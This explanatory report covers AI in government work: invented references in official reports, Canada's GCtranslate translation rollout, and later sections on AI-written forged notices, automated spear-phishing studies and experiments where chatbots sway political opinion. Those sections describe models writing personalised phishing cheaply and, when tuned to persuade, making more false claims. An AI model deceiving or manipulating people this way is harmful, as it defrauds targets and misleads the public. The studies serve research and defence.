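DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) needed more than one round of corrections. On the report's web page, the department announced a new version dated 26 September 2025, with "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". It replaced that version on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, which it did not describe.

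Accounts of the refund also conflict. Rest of World reports that Deloitte returned $290,000 of the $440,000 it had charged, but it seems to have confused two currencies. BABL AI gives $290,000 as the value of the whole contract, and 440,000 Australian dollars were worth roughly that much in US dollars. The department said Deloitte had agreed to repay the final instalment, which would be less than the full price.

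#### Does an invented source change the policy?

Governments have taken opposite positions on whether invented sources undermine a report's findings. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations said that the substance of Deloitte's review was intact and that no recommendation had changed. This is plausible for the technical findings, because they depend on what the code does and not on academic sources. It is less reassuring for any passage that relied on an invented source. If removing the source didn't affect the conclusion, readers may doubt that the conclusion was based on the evidence cited.

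South Africa's communications department also maintained at first that the discrepancies it acknowledged in the draft AI policy did not affect the policy's substance, according to African Insider. The minister, Solly Malatsi, later disagreed. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he calls the failure "not a mere technical issue" and says it has compromised the draft's integrity and credibility.

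Malatsi withdrew the policy on 26 April 2026, a little over two weeks after the government published it for comment. According to The Next Web, nobody had verified the references by the time Cabinet approved it for publication, despite expert consultations and a ministerial review. The site adds that the six known invented references are only the ones that were caught. Rest of World believes this was the first time a government had withdrawn a document for this reason.

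The withdrawal also had a drawback, because the public had been due to comment until 10 June on plans that included a formal AI ethics board. No evidence has emerged that the invented references made those plans worse. But the minister's position seems stronger for a consultation, because people who comment on a draft need to be able to check the reasons for it, and an invented source prevents that.

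The bodies have mostly responded by correcting the document. Newfoundland and Labrador also changed its terms for contractors, who must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning" when they bid. Malatsi promised consequences for the people who drafted the South African policy and for those who should have checked its quality. Chiara Gallese, a researcher in AI law and data ethics, blamed ENISA's errors on its process, which in her view lacked a mandatory verification step and a clear rule for using AI.

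### Invented evidence in a text with legal force

Most of these documents gave advice or proposed a policy, but the HHS notices set conditions that an organisation had to meet to receive public money. If Judge Cooper is right about where the references came from, the notices are the closest case here to a regulation based on machine-made reasoning.

Since 2010, the US Congress has funded local programmes to reduce teen pregnancy. *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (Cooper, US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) explains that three-quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". In June 2026, HHS told applicants they would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which it defined as understanding how the body functions in a state of health. Three days later, it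 cancelled nearly all the existing grants. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued.

On 19 August, Cooper blocked the new policy while the case continues. He found that Congress had meant to fund a range of approaches, that HHS had not properly explained its new conditions, and that it had acknowledged in the notices that there was almost no evidence for "body literacy". The references were not his main reason, and the policy might well have been blocked even if they had all been accurate. But because the law required evidence, HHS could hardly argue that they were unimportant.

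In the ruling, Cooper declined to restore the cancelled grants at this stage, because that decision may belong to another court. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) nevertheless described the ruling as a reprieve for local grants. One of the organisations that sued, Planned Parenthood of the Heartland, had already begun to lay off staff because of the cancellation. Nobody has shown that HHS would have kept the grants if its staff had checked the references.

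Cooper applied the Administrative Procedure Act, which also governs how federal agencies make regulations. Under this law, a court can set aside an agency's decision, including a clearly written regulation, if the agency has not reasonably explained it. An agency that used a model to draft a regulation would therefore need to check the published explanation as carefully as the rule itself. Outsiders may not know which rules to examine, though, because agencies can report AI drafting once for the whole organisation.

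### Errors that nobody reports

Outsiders pointed out the faults in all six documents with bad references, partly because references are unusually easy to check. Anyone can search for a title and find that it doesn't exist, without knowing anything about cybersecurity or teen pregnancy. A person can discover that a "must" has become a "may" only if they have the source text, enough knowledge to compare it with the output, and a reason to bother. The Virginia vaccine notice stayed online for nearly a month, although anyone could read both versions. The Victorian court report was confidential, so only a handful of people could have caught the error about the doll. Published cases will therefore overrepresent invented studies relative to altered duties.

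These cases also don't show how often official documents written with a model are faulty, because the total number of such documents is unknown. The six faulty documents could be six out of a hundred or six out of a hundred thousand. The error rates within each document don't solve this. About 5 per cent of the footnotes in one ENISA report were wrong, as were at least 9 per cent of the sources in the South African draft, but these documents became known because they were faulty. Nobody has checked a random sample of government reports in the same way.

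The Victorian department tried to find out how widespread the problem was, and its experience suggests that a reliable rate would be hard to produce. Senior staff reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year. In 100 of them, they found signs of possible ChatGPT use, such as elaborate or overly positive language, unusual recommendations and American spelling. But the reviewers often couldn't tell whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from the poor practice they had also found in the unit, and they sometimes disagreed. None of the other cases seemed to affect the assessment of risk as badly as the one with the doll, and the regulator agreed after seeing nine examples.

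The hundred cases are therefore neither a count of errors nor a reliable count of documents written with ChatGPT. They also come from a single unit that the department already had reason to worry about. Across the department, almost 900 of about 7,000 employees had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The chief information officer emailed them to ask how they used it, and ten replied.

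In a study of machine translation in British public services, 828 survey respondents said they had used it at work. They included doctors writing instructions for medication, police officers telling people they were under arrest, and social workers trying to protect people from abuse. Twenty-one mentioned using it in connection with consent, for example to a blood test, although the survey had no question about consent. Under National Health Service guidelines, staff should avoid machine translation.

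These users were highly satisfied, and the study found no case in which a translation had directly caused a death or anything comparable. It warns against treating this as proof of safety, because a fluent translation can hide a misunderstanding and most participants didn't speak the languages they needed. One trainee psychologist, a native English speaker with some French, machine-translated letters to patients who read Vietnamese or Polish. A user in that position can judge the tool's speed and convenience, but hardly its accuracy. The survey was of staff, and patients might have answered differently.

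Serious harm does occur in related areas of government. The same researcher notes that asylum seekers have had their cases rejected because of machine translation errors. A similar error in a hospital letter would leave less of a record, since no lawyer or tribunal would check the letter line by line afterwards.

A test in the study shows what such an error might look like. In Britain, to "section" someone means to detain them in hospital under the Mental Health Act. People who are detained this way have rights, including the right to appeal. In late 2024, the researcher used several systems to translate a passage about the Act into Portuguese. Google Translate turned "to section you" into "to dry you". DeepL and Microsoft's translator used a word for being cut or divided into sections. GPT-4, a general language model, did much better, using a phrase that means involuntary admission to hospital.

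Even that could mislead a Brazilian patient, because Brazilian law distinguishes involuntary admission, which a relative or someone else requests, from compulsory admission, which a judge orders. A patient who read the phrase in the Brazilian sense might blame their family for the detention or misjudge how to challenge it. The worst translation, which said that the hospital intended to dry the patient, is arguably the safest because nobody would believe it. GPT-4's Swahili translation described placing the patient under "special supervision" or "special care", which sounds like something a patient might be glad to have, but a professional translator called it "not correct".

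These were tests, and newer models may do better. But in earlier research by the same researcher, a mental health advocate described giving detained patients written information about their rights that had been translated with Google Translate. The advocate learned that the text was "almost unintelligible" only because an interpreter happened to mention it.

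## What happened when Canada gave AI translation to its whole public service?

Like the British staff in that survey, Canada's federal public servants were using free translation websites, so their government decided to offer them a safer AI tool, GCtranslate, which translates between English and French. The government tried it in one department in June 2025 and in six that September, and has been extending it to the whole federal public service since April 2026. Accuracy is especially important because English and French official texts have equal legal force in Canada.

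### Why the Translation Bureau built its own tool

The Translation Bureau, which serves federal departments, had about 1,300 staff in 2025. Demand from departments fell by 17 per cent in the 2023–24 financial year, although they were producing more text. The figure, reported in *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* (Reevely and Hemmadi, 2025), comes from a December 2024 Bureau presentation that their news site obtained through an access-to-information request. The Bureau concluded that people were going elsewhere for translation. Many used free internet tools, which put government text on various servers, some of them outside Canada.

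Other departments had built their own tools. The Justice Department launched JUSTranslate in October 2023 and processed about 20,000 documents with it in the first year, totalling more than 57 million words, including tests. Human translators still handled official legal publications, but staff could use the tool for presentations and for written submissions to courts and tribunals. The department acknowledged that the Bureau would otherwise have done some of this work.

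Speed was a large part of the attraction. In the Canada School of Public Service talk *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026), Zepporah Toh said staff had grown impatient with waiting days or weeks for a translation. Toh, a senior director for AI at the Bureau's parent department, Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), added that the free tools were insecure and lacked Canadian usage.

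The Bureau could address both problems. It had used automated translation since about 1977, starting with weather alerts, and it has an archive of 8 billion words of bilingual text. It trained GCtranslate on this archive and keeps the tool's data in Canada. It also plans to retrain the tool periodically on text that professionals have selected, which should keep unreviewed machine output out of the next version's training material.

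The government hasn't specified in its announcements whether GCtranslate is a dedicated translation system or a language model. GCtranslate probably includes a language model, because Toh described a progression from neural machine translation to generative AI, "which is being used today".

### From one department to 400 million words

PSPC launched the tool for its own staff, about 19,000 people, on 10 June 2025. *GCtranslate*, the Translation Bureau's slide deck for public servants, reports a daily average of 800 users and a million words at PSPC, with a satisfaction rate above 90 per cent. On 25 September the Bureau added five more organisations: the federal police, the finance ministry, Canadian Heritage, the agency that tracks money laundering, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet.

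By then staff had translated more than 60 million words, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025). The total had reached 142 million by Toh's talk later that year. The wider roll-out began on 30 April 2026 and should finish in March 2027. The Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) put the total at over 300 million words in June. Semah's *Traduction : défendre l'expertise humaine face aux progrès technologiques* (2026) quotes a figure of more than 400 million from the latest federal budget.

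Toh said that in three months the tool had translated four times what the Bureau typically handles in a year, probably meaning only the work that PSPC sends to the Bureau. The comparison can't be with the Bureau's whole output. If the tool's 60 million words equalled four years of that output, the Bureau would translate 15 million words a year. The Canadian Association of Professional Employees' *Despite Carney’s efforts, Canada’s bilingualism is not a problem to solve* puts the number of translators there at more than 600, so each would translate only about 100 words a working day.

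Read that way, the figure supports Toh's other point, that staff use the tool for everyday texts that never went to the Bureau. Without it, their realistic options were to use a free website, write in their second language themselves or leave the text untranslated.

About 70 per cent of the words put through the tool were translated into French. The translators' union estimates that more than 90 per cent of all federal translation is into French, so staff seem to use the tool for English unusually often. PSPC also noticed an increase in French-to-English translation after the launch, according to Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants*. This could benefit French speakers, because a francophone analyst can write a memo in French if English-speaking colleagues can easily read it in translation.

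Toh said that PSPC's executives wanted the product out very quickly and that there wasn't time for all the usual project reviews, which might have delayed it by two or three years. Those reviews cover matters such as cost and risk, so skipping some of them doesn't mean the translations went untested. The government says translators have evaluated the tool's output and will keep doing so, but its announcements include word counts rather than the results of those evaluations. Elizabeth Marshman, who teaches translation at the University of Ottawa, told Capital Current that such volumes are impressive but don't guarantee effective communication.

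### Which translations a professional has to check

In May 2026 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for the public service, made GCtranslate the default for "routine internal translation". Under its *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, institutions should start using the tool as soon as they have access. It can handle material up to the Protected B level, which covers information that could seriously harm a person, an organisation or the government if it got out.

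Institutions must have "high-impact" translations, such as those for the public or for ministers, reviewed by a professional translator from the Bureau or a department's own equivalent. For everything else, the Secretariat "strongly recommended" a review to ensure equal quality in both languages but didn't specify who should do it.

The Bureau's slides go into more detail, listing documents in which an error could have serious consequences and others for which AI translation is appropriate. The table shows these lists next to the notice. The guidance for benefits officers is an invented example.

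| Text | Bureau's slides | May 2026 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, regulations and orders | Errors could be serious | Professional review required, since the public reads them |
| Memoranda to Cabinet | Errors could be serious | Professional review required |
| Web pages, news releases, safety advisories, calls for tender | Errors could be serious | Professional review required |
| Strategic plan for a department's own use | Errors could be serious | Required only if the institution counts it as high-impact |
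| Internal guidance for benefits officers | On neither list | Required only if the institution counts it as high-impact |
| Minutes of internal meetings, Teams messages, informal emails | AI translation is appropriate | Review strongly recommended |

The most worrying row is the guidance for benefits officers, which is internal and could easily be mistaken for routine. If the French version changed "may request a medical certificate" to "must request", officers working in French would demand a document that their colleagues working in English treat as optional, and applicants would never see the text that caused the difference.

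Agencies could also weaken the wording of the rules when passing them on to staff. Parks Canada, which runs the country's national parks, introduced the tool to its employees in May 2026 in *Discover GCtranslate* (2026). The notice makes review compulsory for anything intended for the public, but Parks Canada only "strongly recommended" consulting the Bureau for high-visibility content, or where an error could affect safety or public services. It did make the safer choice easy by pointing out that staff can request a revision within the tool and typically get it back in one business day.

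The notice does little to enforce its rule on professional review. Every institution must confirm to the Secretariat within 90 days that it has implemented the tool, but the notice doesn't require it to report how many translations a professional reviewed. A department could therefore confirm on time while using GCtranslate for everything and reviewing too little. The Secretariat promises to monitor performance closely and to reassess the policy within two years.

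According to Semah, the federal budget contains a stronger claim than the notice, which only recommends review for routine texts. The budget claims that a human reviews every text from GCtranslate before anyone uses it. This could be true in a weak sense if "human" includes the employee who ran the translation and glanced at the result. Professional review of every text is harder to believe, because at a million words a day, each of the Bureau's 600-odd translators would have to revise about 1,700 words every working day on top of their other work.

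### A tray becomes a rubbish bin

The Bureau's slides use the words "Bin" and "Poubelle" to warn staff about errors. Reevely and Hemmadi explain the example, which was already in the December 2024 presentation. A photograph shows a sign at what looks like a security checkpoint. The English text tells people to put their keys, coins, pocket knives and phones "in a bin", meaning a tray, but the French text uses *poubelle*, a rubbish bin.

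Another photograph shows a road sign telling cyclists to ride in single file. The French reads *un seul fichier*, which means one computer file or bundle of documents, instead of *à la file*. A web search also turned up *en file indienne*, a Parisian idiom that the reporters say any Canadian public servant would avoid. A tool trained on Canadian government French should handle such choices better than one trained on French from everywhere.

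Both signs appeared in the presentation six months before GCtranslate launched, so they aren't evidence of its error rate. Their errors are also easy to spot, unlike the one in the Virginia vaccine line. Few travellers would throw away their phones because of a sign, and a cyclist would work out what to do. A training slide that shows only absurd errors might teach staff to look for those and miss plausible ones.

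### The errors reported in November 2026

On 3 November 2026, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* reported that GCtranslate had made "a ton of translating errors" in its first six months. At the end of the month, Semah linked to a Radio-Canada report on the Bureau's AI errors and treated the tool's recent failings as typical of the gap between what technology promises and what translators deal with every day.

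Either a good or a bad translation tool could make "a ton" of errors. Staff had translated 142 million words with GCtranslate by late 2025, so an error rate of just one word in 10,000 would mean more than 14,000 errors. A much worse tool could have few reported errors if few people checked its output or reported what they found. To judge GCtranslate from a list of errors, a reader needs to know how many words people checked, how they chose them and how many of the errors changed the meaning.

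If the six months began at the launch in June 2025, the errors came from the prototype, which at most six organisations were using. The government says it has since improved the translations, and errors from 2025 are not evidence for or against that. They do show that the Bureau had reason to tell users to review the output carefully.

Finally, an error in the tool's output isn't necessarily an error in a government document. If an employee or reviser corrected it, the system worked as the Bureau intended. If nobody did, and the text was an email about a meeting room, the harm was probably slight. Uncorrected errors in texts that people rely on are serious, but a count of raw errors can't show how many there were.

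### The fight over 339 posts

The government announced its tool while planning to shrink the Bureau, the office that checks it. In March 2025, news broke that the Bureau intended to cut more than 300 posts over five years, about a quarter of its workforce. The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026) gives the exact number as 339. The Bureau's business plan for 2025 to 2030 attributes the cut to its need to stay financially viable and to an "overall drop" in demand for traditional translation, as departments use free websites or buy AI tools.

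The Bureau intends to cut the posts through attrition, leaving them empty when people retire or resign. Capital Current's report that 339 workers "will lose their jobs" is therefore misleading. PSPC's spokesperson, Mario Morneau, said that the reduction would include administrative and management posts as well as translators, and that the final number could change with demand.

University translation teachers objected early on in a letter, which their allies in the union, the Canadian Association of Professional Employees, published as *Nos droits linguistiques menacés par des machines?* (2025). They warned that AI generally learns from English-language data and can produce hard-to-detect fabrications and French that sounds like English. They also expected it to do worse in specialised fields. The Bureau's archive partly addresses the concern about English-sounding French because it consists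 of French that professionals wrote for Canadian readers, but it does less to address fabrication.

The union's main argument is that the risk falls mostly on francophones. More than 90 per cent of federal translation is from English into French, so francophones are the main readers of translations, while anglophones mostly read originals. The union says a fall in translation quality would therefore create a "two-tier system". Antoine Hersberger, who leads its translation group, gave Capital Current the example of someone checking whether they qualify for a tax credit. If AI translated the explanation and no human reviewed it, the person might miss out on the credit because the French was unclear or slightly wrong.

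The reasoning about francophones seems right to me, and it doesn't depend on how good the tool is. Even if GCtranslate makes fewer mistakes than a tired translator, nearly all the remaining mistakes will be in French. The tax example is a weaker criticism of the policy, because the May 2026 notice requires a professional to review that kind of page, so the example would be a breach of the rule. The real disagreement is over how often departments break that rule.

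In *Fédéral*, an article of 7 December (Vachon, 2026), the union representing about 800 federal translators, interpreters and terminologists complains that more and more translation goes through AI without any review. Hersberger says clients treat the tool's existence as a reason to accept lower quality, and often expect hundreds of thousands of words within a few days. The union's members are well placed to notice this, but they also have jobs at stake. The union's joint protest with two other unions and opposition MPs on 20 October took place just before collective bargaining (Rebei, 2026, *« Le français en paye le prix »*).

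The remaining translators' workloads can grow even as demand falls. Hersberger told Reevely and Hemmadi in 2025 that workloads were growing because the Bureau was sending less work to freelancers, and that requests to review AI translations added to them. The notice could lead to many more of these requests as the roll-out continues. If the Bureau has too few people to meet them, a department with a deadline will be tempted to publish before a translator has reviewed the text.

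Jamie McLennan, who heads Manitoba's association of translators and interpreters, accepts that AI has a place in translation, but told Semah that translators spend their time correcting its output while promises of a much better tool never come true. McLennan may still be right about how revisers spend their days, but the complaint about promises is too pessimistic, given how quickly language models have improved.

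Canada's official languages commissioner, Kelly Burke, accepts that AI can be useful for translation but wants a qualified professional involved to avoid errors. She also says that translation services must meet "the highest standards of quality" and that her office will monitor the cuts closely. Her predecessor, Raymond Théberge, welcomed tools like GCtranslate as an aid to translation and language learning, but warned that reliance on English data could affect the equitable use of French.

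The government replies that it will keep enough staff to meet demand for high-quality translation, use private firms when needed, and change its plans if demand rises. This is reasonable, but demand reflects only what departments ask for, and a department that can't see the errors in its French won't ask for a translator to fix them.

### How to tell whether the French has got worse

Neither side has published figures that would settle the dispute. Word counts and satisfaction ratings show that people use the tool and like it, but not how accurate its translations are.

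The most useful evidence would be a sample of French texts that departments published before June 2025 and another from after the roll-out. Professional translators would compare each text with its English source without knowing when it was published. They would record faults of style separately from changes in what a reader may or must do. Both samples would need the same mix of texts, because tender documents are harder to translate than event notices.

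The samples would also need to be large. Suppose 2 per cent of pages had a serious error before the tool arrived and 4 per cent have one now. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that doubling by the usual statistical standard, the translators would have to check about 1,140 pages from each period. A few dozen bad examples or clean pages would be weak evidence of whether the error rate had changed.

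Shorter deadlines and fewer staff could also lower quality, so to tell whether GCtranslate caused a drop, departments would have to record how they produced each text. The records would need to distinguish human translations from the tool's output, and note whether a professional revised that output, a colleague checked it, or nobody did. Departments could also use these records to calculate what share of public-facing translations a professional reviewed, which is the simplest test of whether they follow the notice.

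The Bureau's revision service is already a good source of evidence. For every text that staff submit, the Bureau can compare the machine's version with the reviser's and count the corrections that restored a lost meaning. This count would overstate the problem if staff mainly submit difficult texts, and it would miss errors in texts that nobody submits. Complaints to the languages commissioner are a poorer guide, because someone who reads only the French may never notice an error, and many bilingual readers will switch to English.

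The pages from before June 2025 are still available, so researchers can still build the first sample. Records of who checked each page are needed more urgently, because nobody can reliably determine later whether a translator read a particular page before a department published it.

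## Can language models be used to pose as officials or sway opinion on policy?

The Canadian dispute is about unintended mistakes, but fraudsters and propagandists can use the same kind of software to mislead people deliberately. Forging a notice or posing as an official to get money or information is a form of social engineering. An organised and usually concealed attempt to change what people think of a policy is called an influence operation. Language models perform both tasks well in experiments, but it is harder to establish how much they add to fraud and propaganda in ordinary life.

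### Why fakes have become cheaper

Bad spelling used to give many fraudsters away. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model removes this clue. A model can also write in a language the fraudster doesn't speak, so someone who knows no Danish can send a Danish pensioner a letter in good Danish.

Agencies can't do much to make their style harder to copy, because they publish thousands of notices and try to make them sound alike so that readers recognise them. A model trained on these notices can write another one, with an effective date, a list of reasons and an apology for any inconvenience.

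Personalizing fraudulent messages used to be expensive. A fraudster could send one vague message to thousands of people, or research a few people and write to each individually, which is known as spear phishing. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) had software do both the research and the writing for about three US cents per email, while a human expert needed seven minutes for each one.

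### The Hangzhou traffic notice

On 16 February 2023, a screenshot spread on the Chinese social media service WeChat. It said that Hangzhou would stop restricting cars by number plate on 1 March. The next day, a local radio station reported that ChatGPT had written the text, according to Ma (2023). Ma's article, *Abolition of driving restrictions 'fake news' created by ChatGPT*, also appeared on the city's official website.

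The text was convincing. Sixth Tone's *A ChatGPT Gag Gone Wrong, a Police Probe, and a Sheepish Apology* describes three detailed reasons for the change and a concession that the restrictions had reduced congestion "to a certain extent". The timing also made the text believable, because Hangzhou had suspended most of its restrictions in December without announcing when they would return, and residents were expecting news. A driver who believed the screenshot could have broken the rules once the city brought them back.

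The resident behind it doesn't seem to have meant to deceive anyone. As a test or a joke, they asked ChatGPT for a news report about the end of the restrictions and shared screenshots of the whole process with a WeChat group. Other people then reposted the text without the explanation. The resident apologised, and the police investigated. The South China Morning Post gives much the same account, but all three articles seem to rely on the same radio report, so they don't independently confirm that ChatGPT wrote the text.

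Anyone could have typed such a notice without AI, but the case shows that a convincing forgery can appear without anyone intending to make one. A label on the chatbot's output might not have helped, since a screenshot can leave the label out.

### Fake voices and a fake FBI website

The better-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve fake people and websites more than fake policies. In May 2025, the FBI warned that someone had been posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the targets were current or former officials.

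In its December 2025 update, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, the FBI says impersonators have posed as members of Congress and as White House, Cabinet and state government officials since at least 2023. They typically start with a text message, move quickly to an encrypted app and discuss a subject the target knows well. Some then ask for money, a copy of a passport or a login code. Others ask about trade and security negotiations, or for an introduction to someone the target knows. Those requests look more like intelligence gathering than theft, though the FBI doesn't say who is responsible.

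In July 2026, the FBI described a scheme in which AI-generated videos on social media showed a senior FBI leader encouraging fraud victims to report their losses online. The link led to a copy of the FBI's complaint website, where victims who filled in the form gave criminals their contact details and told them how much they had already lost. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the FBI also warned of cloned voices of candidates and phony voter registration pages before the US midterm elections. A phony registration page is close to a forged official text because it appears to tell people how to exercise a legal right.

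The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) counts nearly 61,000 complaints between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion, or about $26,000 per complaint. In 1,809 of these cases, criminals targeted people such as immigrants and international students, often by posing as police or diplomats from their home countries. Losses in those cases averaged about $77,000. Fluent text in any language would be particularly useful for this type of fraud.

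However, these totals cover every such scam, and most begin with an ordinary phone call. The FBI says some criminals use AI to look like officials on video calls, but it does not say how many. Software that clones a voice or face is also different from a language model, although a language model could write the script. The warnings therefore show that criminals use AI to pose as officials, but not how much AI has added to the losses.

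Official advice on spotting a fake is getting out of date. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025) tells people to listen for a flat tone or choppy sentences. The FBI gives similar tips, but admits that a cloned voice can sound "nearly identical" to the real one. Both also recommend checking the speaker's identity through a channel people already know is genuine, which works however good the fake is.

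Agencies can help people spot impersonators by telling them what real officials will never do. The US Department of Justice says staff in its Criminal Division will not ask the public for money by text message or through apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. A person who knows this rule can reject a fake request without judging the voice or the grammar. An agency that sometimes asks for payment by text can't offer the same protection.

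### How many people click

The most useful measurement of AI phishing comes from TU Braunschweig, a German university that let Czybik and colleagues send simulated phishing emails to its 7,741 staff. The university told everyone an exercise was coming, but not exactly when.

The researchers searched the web for each email address. When they found information, openly available language models usually used it to write a personalized email, often about a conference or a possible collaboration. For 100 of these people, a phishing expert wrote the email instead, with five minutes for research and two for writing. Most of the other staff had no public information linked to their address, and they received one of two generic emails, either a password scam written by a person or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o. For comparison, the researchers also sent the generic emails to 600 people who had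 information online.

The table shows the share of delivered emails in which the recipient clicked the link.

| Email | All recipients | Only staff with information online |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by the expert | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Personalised by language models | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | About 5% |
| Generic, written by a language model | 3.7% | About 7% |

The paper reports a click rate of 10.0 per cent for the models' personalised emails, but this divides the 330 clicks by the number of emails sent, while the other three rates use the number delivered.

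The last column suggests that personalisation by a model multiplied clicks by about 1.5 to 2 among people with information online, which is less than the near tripling that Czybik and colleagues report. Their comparison also counts staff without a public profile, who could only receive generic emails and clicked on them less often than colleagues with a profile did. The lower estimate is rough, because only about 300 people with information online received each generic email and the figures are averages of three subgroups.

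The models' low cost matters more than the exact ratio, because it lets a criminal accept a much lower success rate. The expert spent 11 hours and 40 minutes on 100 emails that produced 24 clicks, or about half an hour of work per click. The models' 330 clicks cost around $150 in total, or 45 cents each.

Real attacks could do worse than this, because the university's spam filter let every message through, which a criminal can't arrange, and a person who clicks a link may still refuse to enter a password. They could also do better, because staff knew about the exercise and the researchers deliberately used modest models. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, predicts higher click rates with stronger models and less prepared recipients.

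Staff with the most public information about them clicked least, at 6.3 per cent, compared with more than 12 per cent of those with less. This may reassure senior officials, whose careers are usually well documented online. The difference may be partly because the models reused less of the material when they had more of it. A better model might make better use of a long biography.

#### Why another study found 54 per cent

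Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, report much higher rates. Twelve per cent of people who received an ordinary phishing email clicked. The rate was 54 per cent for both emails by human experts and fully automated ones, and 56 per cent for automated emails that a person had helped with.

The study had only 101 participants, about 25 per group, so one more click would raise a group's click rate by about four percentage points. The participants had signed up around universities, described their field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so they were surely more likely to click than staff who had just been warned about phishing.

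The two studies also differ on whether AI can match an expert. In the smaller one, the experts wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI tailored each message. The AI was also a stronger commercial model than the ones in Braunschweig. The Braunschweig comparison is fairer because both the expert and the models wrote individual emails.

Bethany and colleagues tested about 9,000 employees of a large US university and found that generic emails written by a language model worked as well as those by communications professionals. They then questioned 34 people who had entered their login details. The answers suggested that people were influenced by who the sender was, whether the message seemed relevant and how urgent it sounded. A letter about overdue tax scores highly on all of these, but none of the three studies tested a message in a government's name.

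Language models can also help to catch phishing. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 genuine ones. With so few genuine emails, a filter that wrongly flags one in ten would still have a 15 per cent chance of flagging none. This is a serious gap in the evidence for a tax office, because a filter that blocks its real notices could make people miss deadlines.

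### How far a conversation can move opinion

A fraudster needs to deceive only one person for a few minutes, but someone who wants to change public opinion has to persuade many people, and the change has to last until they vote or respond to a consultation. *Large Language Models in Politics and Democracy* (Aoki, 2024) reviews earlier experiments in which AI-written messages raised support for a policy by only 2 to 4 points on a 101-point scale.

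Language models sway opinion more through conversation. The largest study so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *Science*), reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

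The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points on average, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1. If residents' average rating of a council's proposed rent cap were 45, a ten-point effect would raise it to 55. Some residents may have moved a long way and others not at all, so this doesn't mean that one in ten changed sides.

A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. When the researchers contacted people from one of the experiments again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. A ten-point change would have shrunk to about four points, which is still a lot for a conversation that typically took nine minutes.

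Changing someone's answer in a survey is easier than changing what they do, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured actions such as signing petitions and giving money. It found sizeable effects on these too.

#### Better than champion debaters

AI and human persuaders can only be compared fairly if both use the same format. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the human arguments on immigration were videos of 30 to 60 seconds, while a conversation with a chatbot could last over eight minutes. The extra time alone could give the chatbot an advantage.

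Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in the same text-chat format. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had three weeks' notice, paid research time and a top prize of £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI shifted them by a further 4.6 points. Ordinary people did worse than the debaters. None of the 275 people in this part of the research outperformed the AI's average.

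The AI's main advantage was speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then coached the debaters and limited a version of the AI to human speed and messages of about 50 words, and its lead disappeared. AI may therefore have less of an advantage where people exchange short posts than in a long private chat.

In a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers.

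### More facts, less accuracy

The 2025 study tested eight ways of instructing a model to persuade. Telling it to give people information worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. With the information instruction, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten.

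But more of the claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of them using a language model and professional fact-checkers. The training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them systematically less accurate. A model that has to produce 25 factual claims about a rent cap may run out of true ones, so this result doesn't mean that people find false claims more convincing.

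Public bodies could mislead people without meaning to. A health department might ask a model for the most persuasive case for a new vaccination rule, get a page with more evidence and more errors, and publish those errors under its own name.

A group without a large company's resources can still make a model persuasive. In the same study, the researchers generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and had a second model pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the effect of a small, openly available model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Small models of this kind can run on a laptop, so restrictions at the big AI companies wouldn't stop a determined group.

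Telling the model about the person it was trying to persuade helped very little, adding less than half a point on average. Personal detail seems to matter much more in phishing, probably because a phishing email has to look as if it was meant for the recipient, while an argument about rent can convince a stranger.

### Will it work outside an experiment?

Participants in the British study were paid to talk to a chatbot. They could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, so the conversations evidently held their interest. A real campaign would have more trouble getting people to start a conversation than keeping them in it.

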